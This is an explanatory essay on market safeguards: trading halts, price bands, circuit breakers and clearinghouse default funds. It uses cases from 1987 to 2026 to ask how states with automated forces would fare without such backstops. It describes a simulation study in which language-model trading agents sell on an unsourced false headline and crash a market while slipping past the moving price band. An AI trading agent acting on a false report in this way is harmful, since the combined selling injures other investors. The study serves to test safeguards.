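# Market backstops and rivalry between states: what can be stopped, cancelled or repaired, and what cannot

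## Market crashes, machine rivalry and the comparison with states

A market backstop limits the damage after something goes wrong in trading, rather than preventing the error. In stock and futures markets, an exchange can stop trading for a few minutes, a guarantor can pay when a trader cannot, and officials can cancel certain trades afterward. States that threaten or fight one another have no authority above them that could do the same. This contrast matters more as armed forces automate parts of their work, because markets offer a detailed public record of what happens when fast programs built by rivals interact.

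An exchange is a marketplace that matches buyers and sellers of shares or other financial contracts. An order is an instruction to buy or sell. A limit order sets the worst price the customer will accept, while a market order is filled at whatever price is available. A stop-loss order becomes a market order to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. A trading algorithm is a computer program that sends orders according to its owner's rules for when to trade, how much, and at what price. Traders call a market liquid when enough orders are waiting on both sides for someone to sell a large amount without moving the price much. Many of those orders come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell all day and profit from the small gap between the two prices.

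Some contracts trade in one place only, or nearly so. Such an exchange is a central venue: orders must pass through it, and it can therefore refuse or delay them. American shares had moved a long way from that model by 2010. According to CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the New York Stock Exchange handled 79.1 per cent of the trading in its own listed companies in 2005 and 25.1 per cent in 2009. The rest went to other exchanges, to private trading systems, and to more than 200 brokers who filled customers' orders in house. (The CFTC, or Commodity Futures Trading Commission, regulates futures in the United States; the SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates shares.)

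### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

A flash crash is a very fast price collapse that largely reverses within minutes or hours. The best-known one took place in American markets on 6 May 2010. The fullest official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch reprinted an edited version of its summary in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

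Investors feared that day that Greece would default on its debts, and at about 1 p.m. New York time the euro began to drop sharply. By 2:30 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, had lost about 2.5 per cent. Waiting buy orders for the E-mini, a futures contract on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

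At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. The program aimed to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Within the past year, the company had made a sale at least as large by entering some orders by hand and using several programs that adjusted for price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, while the whole sale this time took about twenty minutes.

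High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell enormous numbers of contracts but hold few for long, probably bought the first batch. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold roughly 2,000 to get back to their usual small holdings. In the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the market's volume. The 9 per cent rule did harm here because the higher volume made the selling program send its orders faster, although buyers had arguably not yet absorbed the earlier ones. The price fell about 3 per cent in four minutes.

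By 2:45 waiting buy orders for the E-mini had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. Over about fifteen seconds high-frequency traders bought and resold more than 27,000 contracts, many of them to each other, and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The price fell another 1.7 per cent. At 2:45:28 the exchange's systems paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to rise. The selling program continued until about 2:51, while the price was rising.

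Individual shares were disrupted most after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many firms that supply liquidity had programmed their trading systems to stop and wait for a person if prices moved past a certain threshold. On 6 May many of these systems stopped at about the same time. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real or caused by a data fault, how much more their firm could afford to lose, and whether the exchanges would later cancel some of its trades and leave it holding half of a position. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms resumed trading but offered less liquidity, others traded by hand in a few shares, and a significant number left the market altogether.

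In some shares, the only orders left were stub quotes. Market makers had to show a buying and a selling price at all times, and they could meet this duty with placeholder prices far from any sensible value, at which nobody meant to trade. Market orders to sell, many of them stop-loss orders from small investors, therefore executed at a cent, and some orders to buy executed at $100,000. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from nearly $40 a share to one cent and recovered within seconds. Bids were about $30 at 2:47:47 and one cent by 2:47:54, and within a single second some sellers received a cent while others received more than $30.

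The Dow reached its low between 2:45 and 2:47, nearly 1,000 points below the previous day's close. By about 3:00 most shares were trading at ordinary prices again, and the index ended the day down 3.2 per cent. More than 98 per cent of shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel the more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away. In preliminary work, CFTC and SEC staff counted about 102,000 trades at 10 per cent or more below the 2:40 price. Most of these were less than 60 per cent below and stood.

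The causes remain in dispute. The regulators' staffs stressed how the large sale interacted with other programs in a nervous market. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". Others give more weight to high-frequency traders or to deliberate manipulation.

### Faithful delegates

In the official accounts, the firms' programs traded, stopped or sold by the rules their owners had chosen, and the harm came from their combined effect. A similar danger can arise between states when each uses a faithful delegate, an AI system that does what its own state or owner wants. The danger then comes from interaction with rivals rather than from disobedience. Writers on military technology have used the 2010 crash to picture a "flash war", a conflict that automated systems start or escalate faster than people can intervene.

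The big selling program is a slightly awkward example of faithfulness. It followed its instructions exactly, but the company that ran it almost certainly did not want to push down the price of what it was selling, so part of the fault lay in the instructions. The market makers' automatic stops are a better example. A firm is prudent to quit a market it no longer understands, and the stops protected each firm as intended. But the regulators' staffs noted, in the summary that MarketWatch reprinted, that one participant's withdrawal may do little to the market as a whole, while a crisis can develop if many withdraw at the same time. Making any one program more obedient would not have helped with that.

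Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each AI agent with its own principal is not enough to prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. By "conflict" they mean a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and they call failures among agents that share a goal "miscoordination". They also argue, citing a study of the 2010 crash among other work, that errors that would be tolerable in isolation can compound in a network of agents. Both mechanisms could operate between states as well as in markets. The paper notes that groups of advanced AI agents, though still rare, already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle.

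The programs of 2010 mostly followed fixed rules, and the one that sold the E-minis followed a very simple one. A more capable system might have noticed that it was driving the price down and waited. It might also adapt to what its rivals do, and Hammond and colleagues list systems that adapt to one another as a source of dangerous feedback loops. The crash therefore shows that loyal programs can do collective damage, but it is much weaker evidence of how often more advanced ones would.

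It is also unclear why the damage was so limited. One explanation is that competition between machines is fairly safe, and the market corrected itself within half an hour because prices overshot and people and programs with money to spend came back for the bargains. If so, rival states might also expect their automated systems to fail occasionally and recover. The other explanation is that the market had help. Someone could stop the trading, someone guaranteed the traders' payments, and someone could cancel the worst trades. If that help kept a bad fifteen minutes from becoming something worse, the record of trading algorithms is evidence about machines competing with backstops, and it offers little comfort to states that have none.

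### Pausing, absorbing, cancelling and compensating

The answer depends on what "backstop" means, since the word covers four kinds of help that are easy to confuse. A pause halts trading or hostile action but leaves past actions standing. Absorbing a loss means taking it over from a party that cannot bear it, so that it does not ruin others in turn. The loss is as large as before, but the party that takes it over can survive it. Cancellation means treating a completed trade as if it had never been made. Compensation means paying for a loss without undoing it.

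One mistaken order can bring all four into use. In this example, which uses invented figures and simplified rules, a customer asks a broker to sell 10,000 shares trading at $40, but the broker's clerk types 1,000,000. The order uses up the waiting buy orders, and the price plunges.

First the exchange pauses trading in the share. By then the broker has sold 600,000 shares at an average of $30. The halt gives the broker time to notice the mistake and withdraw the other 400,000, but it doesn't reverse the sales already made.

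The exchange then cancels the most extreme trades, say 200,000 shares that sold for an average of $20. Those buyers get their money back, and the broker no longer owes them any shares. The price has meanwhile returned to $40, so cancellation spares the broker a $4 million loss and takes a $4 million gain from the buyers, who had done nothing wrong.

That leaves 400,000 shares sold at an average of $35, of which the customer owned 10,000. The broker has to buy the other 390,000 at $40, losing $5 on each, or $1.95 million in total. If the broker has only $1 million, it fails. In a market with a clearinghouse, a body that becomes buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer, the people who bought the shares still receive them, because the clearinghouse owes them delivery whatever happens to the broker. The clearinghouse absorbs the remaining $950,000, partly out of collateral collected beforehand.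 At this stage nobody has undone any trades, and the money is still lost.

The last party is the customer, who wanted to sell 10,000 shares at about $40 and received $35. The sale stands, but the broker, or its insurer if the broker has failed, pays the customer $50,000. Because shares of a company are interchangeable, this leaves the customer in about the same position as if the order had been accurate.

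Now suppose that one state's automated defence system mistakes a neighbour's transport aircraft for an incoming attack. It fires a missile, exactly as its commanders set it up to do in an attack, and brings down the aircraft with forty people on board. The neighbour has its own automated system, which follows its instructions just as reliably and is set up to retaliate.

It is unclear who could pause both systems, even for a few minutes, and whether both governments would comply. There may also be no body that could absorb the loss, so that the neighbour does not try to recover it by force and its allies do not join in. A court or council might not be able to declare the launch void, and it is unclear what such a ruling would change for the people on the aircraft. The first state can offer money to the families, but the neighbour might not accept it, and the offer might not arrive before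 the second missile.

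## How exchanges stop trading, and when a stop fails

An exchange can pause trading because its own computers match orders into trades, and it can switch off the matching. Traders' programs may keep sending orders, and their owners need not agree to the halt or even know about it. No comparable system sits between two states whose automated forces are firing at each other, so a hotline or an agreed pause works only if both states choose to respect it.

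Exchanges differ in what triggers a halt, how long it lasts and how many other markets must also stop. Most failures come from one of these choices.

### Five seconds in Chicago

A Chicago Mercantile Exchange feature called stop logic briefly halted trading in the E-mini on 6 May 2010. It guards against stop-loss orders setting one another off. If many traders have left such orders just below the current price, the first sales push the price down to where the next orders take effect, and those sales trigger more. The price can fall a long way without anyone making a new decision.

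The IFM (2011), an educational body for the financial industry, explained that stop logic aims to keep such orders from trading below the contract's "no-bust range", the range of prices within which the exchange lets trades stand. Stop logic puts the market into a "reserve" state, in which traders can enter, change or cancel orders but the exchange completes no trades.

In the official account, quoted by Mother Jones (2010), selling pressure eased somewhat during the five-second stop and buyers showed more interest. The exchange gave the stop much of the credit for the recovery, and argued in a statement reproduced by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) that the pause let traders put in badly needed orders, which ultimately led to the rally. The exchange had an obvious interest in this view, but the regulators' staffs, in slides published by the SEC (2010), also dated the rebound from the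 stop.

Five seconds is too short for a person to find out why prices have fallen, but it is a long time for a program. A program that offers to buy during a chain of forced sales will probably own something worth less a moment later. During the stop, it can place, change or withdraw an offer before anything trades, which is a plausible reason for buyers to come back. But the E-mini was at its lowest price of the day when the stop began, so the low price alone might have attracted them, and one afternoon is not enough evidence to tell.

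A joint committee that advised the two regulators thought the stop had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Its members warned that five seconds might not be enough after major news, when traders would need to work out what it meant.

The stop also covered only one contract on one exchange. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* also looks at SPY, a fund that tracks the same share index and trades like a share. By the time the E-mini stopped, waiting orders to buy SPY had shrunk to about 600,000 shares, a quarter of the morning's level. After the stop, the E-mini recovered first and SPY followed. But the Chicago exchange had no power over individual shares, and more than two minutes after the stop ended, Accenture shares sold for a cent.

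### Price bands for single shares

American exchanges responded with a plan called Limit Up-Limit Down, filed in April 2011. It replaced an earlier trial of halts for single shares, as the SEC recorded in 2019. Because a share trades in many places, halting it on one exchange would only send orders to another. The plan therefore binds every trading centre, including private ones, in effect treating them as a single exchange. Each must have policies designed to prevent trades outside a band of permitted prices, and the SEC can enforce this.

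The band surrounds a reference price, the average price of trades in the previous five minutes. According to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*, it extends 5 per cent either way for the most heavily traded shares priced above $3, 10 per cent for other shares above $3, and further for cheaper shares.

A heavily traded share that has averaged $40 over the past five minutes may trade between $38 and $42. If heavy selling pushes the lowest offer to sell down to $38, the share enters a "limit state", and sellers may not go lower. According to a fact sheet from the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), the share leaves this state if, within fifteen seconds, buyers take everything on offer at that price or the sellers withdraw. Otherwise the exchange that lists the company declares a five-minute pause, which applies everywhere. Trading restarts with an auction, in which the exchange collects orders and then fills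 them together at a single price.

The band immediately blocks trades at absurd prices. With a 5 per cent band in 2010, nobody could have sold a $40 share for a cent. But if a company really has lost a fifth of its value, a fixed floor would keep its shares from trading at the right price. The pause and the auction let the price move to a new level, and the band moves with it. In their night-trading proposal, which the SEC published as the *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges describe the pause as a brief chance for traders to reconsider what they want and to supply more liquidity.

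The limit up-limit down system has paused trading needlessly and has also let bad trades through. In 2016 the SEC approved a change to how the plan sets a share's first reference price of the day. FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves "Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan Amendment to Prevent Trading Pauses* explained that the old method could halt shares that had not moved in any extraordinary way. Exchanges also used to double the price bands in the first fifteen minutes of the day, when prices swing most. Wider bands cause fewer needless pauses but permit worse trades. When the exchanges asked to make the plan permanent, they proposed to end the doubling, as Markets Media reported.

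Trading pauses can also lead to more pauses. On the morning of 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower, exchanges paused trading in many individual shares and funds, and paused some of them again soon after they reopened. A fund is hard to price while some of the shares it holds are not trading, so halts that protected sellers of one share made it harder for buyers of another to return.

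A halted share reopens through an auction whose price must stay within limits called collars. If the collars are too narrow for the orders that have piled up, the share may reopen at a price still too high for most buyers and fall straight into another halt. The SEC's *Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2017) discusses the design of these collars and the risk of triggering another pause.

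### Halting the whole market

Pauses in single shares do little when the whole market falls, so American exchanges also have market-wide circuit breakers. The New York Stock Exchange introduced them in 1988, after the 1987 crash (Fortune, 2020). Under the current rules, set out in the NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), trading stops for at least fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent below. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

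Each of the two shorter halts can happen only once a day, and only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. If the market falls 7 per cent, reopens and extends its loss to 12 per cent, there is no second market-wide halt. Traders may cancel waiting orders during a halt. Options, contracts whose value depends on a share's price, also stop trading, and the exchanges void any options trades made after the trigger.

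On 9 March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, a 7 per cent fall halted trading six minutes after the market opened. It was the first market-wide halt since October 1997, according to WABE's *How Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work*. More followed that month. Hui Chen, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wondered in an MIT Sloan article whether it had been necessary to pause so often during "a major fundamental shock".

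His doubt applies to South Korea in 2026 too. On 15 October the Korea Exchange stopped trading for twenty minutes after its main index, the Kospi, fell more than 8 per cent. 444's *Olyan eladási hullám indult az AI-t övező bizonytalanságok miatt* (2026) reported that this was the ninth such halt of the year. Investors were worried about American inflation and about whether spending on artificial intelligence would pay off, and sold the big chipmakers hardest. The index ended the day down 7.57 per cent, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026), close to its level when trading stopped.

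The buyers who came back in May 2010 found bargains, but in Seoul many investors had changed their minds about what the companies were worth. A halt gives buyers time to return, but they may not want the shares. The halt in Seoul may still have prevented something worse that day, since we cannot know what would have happened without it.

UA.News also reported that American funds holding Korean shares can keep trading while trading in Seoul is halted, and their prices may drift away from the value of those shares. The Korea Exchange also has a narrower tool, which it calls a sidecar, that suspends only program trading linked to index futures and lets ordinary share trading continue.

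### Trading through the night

Five American exchanges have conditional approval to trade shares from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., and *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies* (Walia, 2026) gives the starting date as 6 December 2026. Private trading systems already operate at those hours. Overnight trading more than quadrupled in a year, but SEC staff put it at only about 0.9 per cent of all share volume, according to Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026).

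The market-wide halts apply only in the regular daytime session (NBC Los Angeles, *How much do stocks have to drop before trading is halted?*, 2025). S&P 500 futures have their own overnight limit. If they fall 7 per cent, trading in them stops until someone is willing to buy at that price.

The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets a fixed price band for single shares at night, in place of the moving one. The band is based on two reference prices, the official close and the last ordinary-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. Its floor is 20 per cent below the lower price, and its ceiling is 20 per cent above the higher. For shares that closed at $1 or more, the band must extend at least $3 each way, so a $10 share could fall to $7, a drop of 30 per cent.

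There are no automatic pauses at night. If a share's price reaches the floor, trading centres will not trade the share below it. The exchange that lists the company may choose to call a halt, but the share then stays halted until the night session ends. In their proposal, the exchanges said they expected too few orders at night for a reopening auction to work. A pause helps by giving buyers time to come back, but at night there may be hardly any. The exchanges plan to replace the fixed bands with sliding ones in 2027, once they have data.

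### The rush before a halt

A trading halt gives buyers time to return, but it also prevents anyone from selling while it lasts. If trading halts when the market is down 7 per cent, someone who must raise cash before the evening may sell when it is down 6 per cent rather than risk being unable to sell. If enough people do this, their sales push the fall to 7 per cent and trigger the halt. Researchers call this the magnet effect.

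*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares how a mathematical model of a market behaves with and without a breaker. Chen is the professor who had questioned the halts of 2020. In the model with a breaker, as the price approaches the threshold, its swings grow much larger, trading volume jumps, and large drops become more likely. Because of these larger swings, the breaker itself makes the price more likely to reach the threshold, a result also stated in an early version of the paper (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017). The paper also found support for the model's predictions in market data.

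In a later draft of their paper, circuit breakers can have a negative or positive effect on investors as a whole, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023). The effect depends on how much of investors' trading serves to share risk, for example by passing shares to someone better able to bear a loss, and how much is irrational speculation. A halt presumably does more harm when it blocks trading that shares risk.

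China's experience did the most damage to the case for circuit breakers. The country introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and withdrew it within days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts on 4 and 7 January failed to steady the market, made prices slower to reflect what shares were worth, and added to price swings and speculation. It also found signs that differences in what traders knew and imbalances between buy and sell orders shaped the magnet effect near the thresholds. Individual investors dominate Chinese share trading, so a market of large institutions might respond differently.

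*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) gives a more precise figure from a smaller sample, a group of shares that hit their own price ceilings during a market collapse. By one of its measures, the pull towards the ceiling became six times as strong when the market index came within 3 per cent of a general halt. Because these shares were rising, the result suggests that an approaching halt can hurry buyers as well as sellers, though a few shares in one collapse are weak evidence.

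The magnet effect depends on traders knowing where the threshold is. In the United States the exact figure is public. In April 2025 NBC Los Angeles reported that trading would first halt the following Monday if the S&P 500 fell to 4,718.89. A theoretical paper, *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, finds that the effect is weaker when the size of recent price swings triggers the halt, instead of a set price. Chicago's five-second stop probably has less pull because a seller loses very little by being locked in for five seconds. A ceasefire announced in advance may give armies the same motive as sellers, since each side can gain by acting before it starts.

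### Pauses and language-model traders

The exchange rules date from a time when trading programs followed fixed instructions. In the preprint *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested these rules in a simulated market with newer programs, in which a large language model reads prices and news and decides what to do.

They first measured how three models trade: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received 108 market descriptions, three times each, which gave recent prices and the model's position of 300 shares. Some also included an unsourced headline that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. DeepSeek and Gemini sold whenever the headline appeared, and Luna sold in 77 per cent of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Without the headline, Luna did nothing, Gemini often bought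 after a fall, and DeepSeek tended to sell after a large fall if its position was already losing money.

Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in which up to 800 agents, following these measured decisions, traded a single stock worth $100 a share. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below that value. Each agent held 300 shares and decided once every four minutes, about as long as one widely used trading system takes at its fastest. The researchers ran each setting fifty times, using the same fifty sets of random events for every setting, so that any difference in results came from the setting.

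A false headline had almost no effect on this market when no agents were trading. With 200 DeepSeek agents, it made the price fall by at least 5 per cent in 92 per cent of runs, and with 300 or more agents of any of the three kinds, it did so in every run. Nobody had tampered with the agents. They read the false report and sold to protect their owners, and their combined sales pushed the price down before the other traders could absorb them.

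The simulated version of Limit Up-Limit Down never started a pause in 300 runs across the three models, with 200 or 400 agents. With 400 DeepSeek agents and the exchange rule in force, the price still fell 8.2 per cent.

The reason is that the band moves. The agents' sales were spread over about four minutes, and the five-minute average fell along with the price. Suppose a share has stood at $100 for some time and then loses $2 a minute for four minutes, reaching $92. The last five minutes now consist of one minute at $100 and four minutes at an average of $96. The reference price is $96.80, and the floor, 5 per cent lower, is $91.96. The share has lost 8 per cent and is still four cents above its floor. If the same fall had taken one minute, the reference price would have been $99.20 and the floor $94.24, and the share would have hit the floor on the way down.

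The band is designed to move so that a share can settle at a new value after real news, but it moves in the same way when several hundred agents sell on a false report. A fixed band would not move, but the 20 per cent band planned for night trading is far too wide to catch a fall of this size.

In the second test, the crash began outside the agents, when a program sold 220,000 shares in five minutes. The program alone lowered the price by 9.2 per cent. With 400 DeepSeek agents present, the price fell by 17.3 per cent because they sold as it dropped. This time the exchange's rule did trigger pauses, about two in each run, and limited the fall to 12.9 per cent.

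Two controls outside the language model did better, and neither had to wait four minutes for a model's response. One froze new orders for ten minutes when the price dropped unusually far within a minute. The other capped each agent at 300 shares and barred it from further trading once it had lost 3 per cent. With both in place, the outside crash returned to 9.2 per cent, the same as without agents, and the false headline lowered the price by 1.1 per cent, compared with about 9.6 per cent with no controls.

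When Wang and Saxena replaced the loss limit with a stop-loss order, so that an agent sold its shares at a 3 per cent loss instead of just ceasing to trade, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each round of sales pushed other agents past their limits, which is the chain that stop logic is meant to break. The freeze also caused unnecessary halts. In an hour with no shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average, and the more active Gemini agents 2.4 times.

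The exact figures deserve caution because the simulated market has a single share and a group of traders who always know what it is worth, and because the crashes depend partly on how closely the agents' decisions bunch together in time. When agents decided at different intervals, between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13 per cent of headline runs instead of 100 per cent, although 600 still did so in 97 per cent. The number of agents needed to crash the market rose in proportion to its depth. The explanation of the moving band is more reliable because it follows from the rule's arithmetic.

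The agents' owners or brokers apply both controls, so no central venue is needed. Wang and Saxena point out that American rules already require brokers to block orders above set limits, and that European rules require algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their waiting orders at once. They inspected the published code of seven trading-agent designs, and none enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. A state could likewise put hard limits on its own automated systems without anyone's permission, but its rival's systems would keep running.

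## How clearinghouses contain a default

A clearinghouse's job is to protect the people to whom a failed firm already owes money. A trading halt or a hard limit on a firm's own program doesn't help them, because it restricts only future trading.

### One contract becomes two

Suppose firm A agrees to buy 100 barrels of oil from firm B in three months, at $70 a barrel. When the clearinghouse accepts the trade, it replaces this contract with two. A will buy the oil from the clearinghouse at $70, and the clearinghouse will buy it from B at the same price. Lawyers call this novation. The clearinghouse gains on one contract exactly what it loses on the other, so it isn't betting on the price of oil, but it does carry the risk that A or B will fail. If oil rises to $80 and B goes bankrupt, A still gets its oil at $70, and the clearinghouse must cover the $1,000 difference.

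When every contract is with the same clearinghouse, debts can cancel out, which traders call netting. Suppose A owes B 100, B owes C 90, and C owes A 80. Without a clearinghouse, if A doesn't pay, B may not be able to pay C. With one, A owes 100 and is owed 80, so it pays 20. B is owed 100 and owes 90, so it receives 10, and C is owed 90 and owes 80, so it also receives 10. A's payment of 20 settles all 270 of debt. If A defaults, the shortfall is 20 instead of 100.

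*Designing On-Chain Options* (2026), a paper on decentralised finance, lists novation, netting and the sharing of extreme losses among members as the three things a clearinghouse's central position makes possible. That position also concentrates risks that many firms used to carry. Clearing can also undo some netting. If X owes Y 100 on interest-rate contracts and Y owes X 100 on currency contracts, the two debts cancel. If the firms move only the interest-rate contracts to a clearinghouse, X owes the clearinghouse 100 while Y still owes X 100.

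### Who pays, and in what order

Clearinghouses deal only with their members, mostly banks and brokers, and other traders go through a member. Each member posts two kinds of margin. Variation margin settles the gains and losses on its positions, usually every day. Initial margin is a deposit against what the clearinghouse might lose from the member's last payment until it has got rid of the member's positions. Members also pay into a shared default fund.

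Suppose a member fails, and closing its positions leaves a loss of 100. The clearinghouse first takes 70 from the failed member, 60 of it from the member's initial margin and 10 from its share of the default fund. It then puts in 5 of its own capital. The last 25 comes from the other members' shares of the fund, even though they did nothing wrong. The industry calls this sequence the default waterfall.

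The clearinghouse's 5 is a small sum, but because the clearinghouse pays it before touching the other members' money, it loses something whenever it has set margins too low. If the fund runs out, the clearinghouse can demand further payments from the surviving members. The Bank of England's *2025 CCP Stress Test* (2025) sets out the same order for British clearinghouses. (CCP stands for central counterparty, the regulators' name for a clearinghouse.)

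### Lehman's swaps, September 2008

When the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, it left a portfolio of interest rate swaps at LCH.Clearnet, a clearinghouse in London. In these swaps, two parties exchange interest payments, typically a fixed rate for a variable one, on an agreed sum that never changes hands. The agreed sums for Lehman's 66,390 cleared swaps came to $9 trillion, according to LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008). A small move in interest rates could cause large losses on a portfolio that size.

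Financial News reported that the clearinghouse declared Lehman's companies in default at 9:15 that morning and that traders had begun hedging the swaps by 9:40. Member banks had agreed beforehand to lend experienced traders. These traders took positions that would gain when Lehman's lost, and they reviewed the risk every day. Between 24 September and 3 October, LCH.Clearnet auctioned the hedged portfolio to its members in five parts, one for each currency.

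The close-out used about a third of the margin Lehman had posted, according to *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. LCH.Clearnet did not use its default fund, and it told Energy Risk (2010) that it had returned about two-thirds of the margin to Lehman's administrator. The buyers in those auctions were Lehman's competitors, who had good reason to help because they would have had to pay if the sale had gone badly.

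Other clearinghouses had a harder time. Varma's *Lehman and the Derivative Exchanges* notes that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paid the dealer who took over Lehman's interest-rate positions about 1.5 times the collateral held for them. Spare collateral that Lehman had posted for other kinds of contract covered the difference. Varma wondered whether the exchange had asked for too little margin, whether prices had simply moved that far, or whether it had sold in a panic.

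### One Norwegian trader, September 2018

Ten years later a far smaller portfolio caused more damage. Einar Aas, who traded on his own account in Norway, had bet that German and Nordic electricity prices would move closer together. Weather forecasts and a change in German policy on carbon emissions pushed the prices apart. On 10 September 2018 he failed to meet a margin call from Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden, which declared him in default the next morning.

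Nasdaq Clearing invited four other members to bid for his positions. The winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond his collateral. The clearinghouse covered the first €7 million itself, and the remaining €107 million came from a €166 million fund that the other members had paid into. One trader's default used up nearly two-thirds of the fund. Solsvik and Karagiannopoulos reported in *Nasdaq's Nordic clearing buffer almost fully restored after power trader's default* that the other members had until the end of the following Monday to refill it, or they would be in default themselves.

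The margin had been too low for two reasons. Nasdaq Clearing assumed that German and Nordic prices would keep moving together, so it gave Aas a 50 per cent discount, although his whole bet was on the gap between them. It also charged him nothing extra for the size of his position, which made up a large share of a shrinking market. Anyone who bought it would have trouble selling it again, and would therefore bid less. Lehman's portfolio was much bigger, but it was fairly balanced, and its market was bigger still. Finansinspektionen, the Swedish regulator, found serious deficiencies at the clearinghouse and fined it 300 million kronor, as it announced in *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*.

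A trading error can have the same effect. In December 2013 one caused a small Korean broker to default, and the surviving members of its clearinghouse absorbed more than $40 million in losses, according to BIS's *CCP failures* (2018). In both cases the arrangement worked as designed. The fund contained the losses, which fell on firms that had taken no part in the trades.

### Hong Kong, October 1987

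The BIS counted only three clearinghouse failures in the fifty years to 2018: one in Paris in 1974, one in Kuala Lumpur in 1983, and that of the Hong Kong Futures Guarantee Corporation. Unmet margin calls triggered all three.

In Hong Kong, three separate bodies shared the work. An exchange ran trading in futures on the local share index, a clearing company collected margin, and the Guarantee Corporation promised payment. The official inquiry, reprinted in *The Closure of the Stock Exchange of Hong Kong* (1988) by the SFC, Hong Kong's securities regulator, concluded that this division confused lines of responsibility and hindered proper risk management. Trading in the futures had grown almost twentyfold in 17 months, but the Guarantee Corporation had HK$15 million in capital and about HK$7.5 million in reserves.

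On 19 October 1987 share prices in Hong Kong fell 11.1 per cent, and New York then had its worst day on record. The next morning Hong Kong's stock exchange closed for the rest of the week, and the futures exchange followed. Customers who had bet on rising prices began to default on their debts. By the end of the day, brokers had not paid HK$108 million of the HK$382 million in margin calls. The unpaid amount was nearly five times everything the guarantor owned.

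The chairman of the futures exchange wanted to end all outstanding contracts at the last price before the closure. Brokers had warned the government against this. Many of the holders who stood to gain from the contracts were overseas institutions that had sold futures to protect HK$5 billion to HK$6 billion of shares. If their contracts were cancelled, they would have to sell the shares, and the stock market would fall further. The government refused to end the contracts. It also rejected an initial proposal that it contribute HK$1 billion, arguing that the guarantor's shareholders should pay.

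By the end of the weekend the government had agreed to lend after all. The guarantor borrowed HK$2 billion, half from the government's Exchange Fund and the rest from its own shareholders and a group of brokers. The overseas institutions promised not to sell their shares unless they closed the matching futures, and they kept the promise. When the exchanges reopened on 26 October, share prices fell 33 per cent in a day. The government and three banks arranged another HK$2 billion overnight, but the guarantor never needed it.

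According to the inquiry, the guarantor drew HK$1.795 billion of the first loan. The Provisional Legislative Council's *Current status of the "Life Boat Loan"* (1997) gives the figure as slightly less than HK$2 billion. A special levy on trading and money recovered from the defaulters had repaid the loan, with interest, by June 1995. Lenders therefore supplied the money that kept the market open in 1987, but people who traded in Hong Kong over the next six years bore part of the loss.

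### When margin calls spread the trouble

Margin protects the clearinghouse by requiring members to find cash quickly, often when it is hardest to raise. A fund that has to pay by tomorrow may sell whatever it can. Its sales push prices down, so other firms holding the same assets lose money and get margin calls too. *Agent-based Liquidity Risk Modelling for Financial Markets* (2025) describes the same loop starting when a clearinghouse sells a failed member's positions and the lower prices set off further calls. Margin calls also played a part in the 2022 nickel crisis at the London Metal Exchange.

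The two kinds of margin strain the market differently. Variation margin passes through the clearinghouse from those who have lost to those who have gained, so the money stays in the system, although the losers have to raise it first. The clearinghouse holds initial margin. In the scenario for the Bank of England's 2025 test, members and their clients had to raise about £40 billion of variation margin, according to PostTrade 360, and £8.4 billion of initial margin. The initial margin took a net £7 billion of cash out of the market.

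Initial margin also tends to rise when prices become unstable, because clearinghouses base it on recent price swings. In Britain it rose after the shocks of 2022 and fell once they had passed. In Hong Kong the deposit on each futures contract rose from HK$10,000 to HK$25,000 on the day the market reopened, when members could least afford it. A clearinghouse can avoid such jumps by keeping margin high in quiet years, but traders then pay for protection they rarely use.

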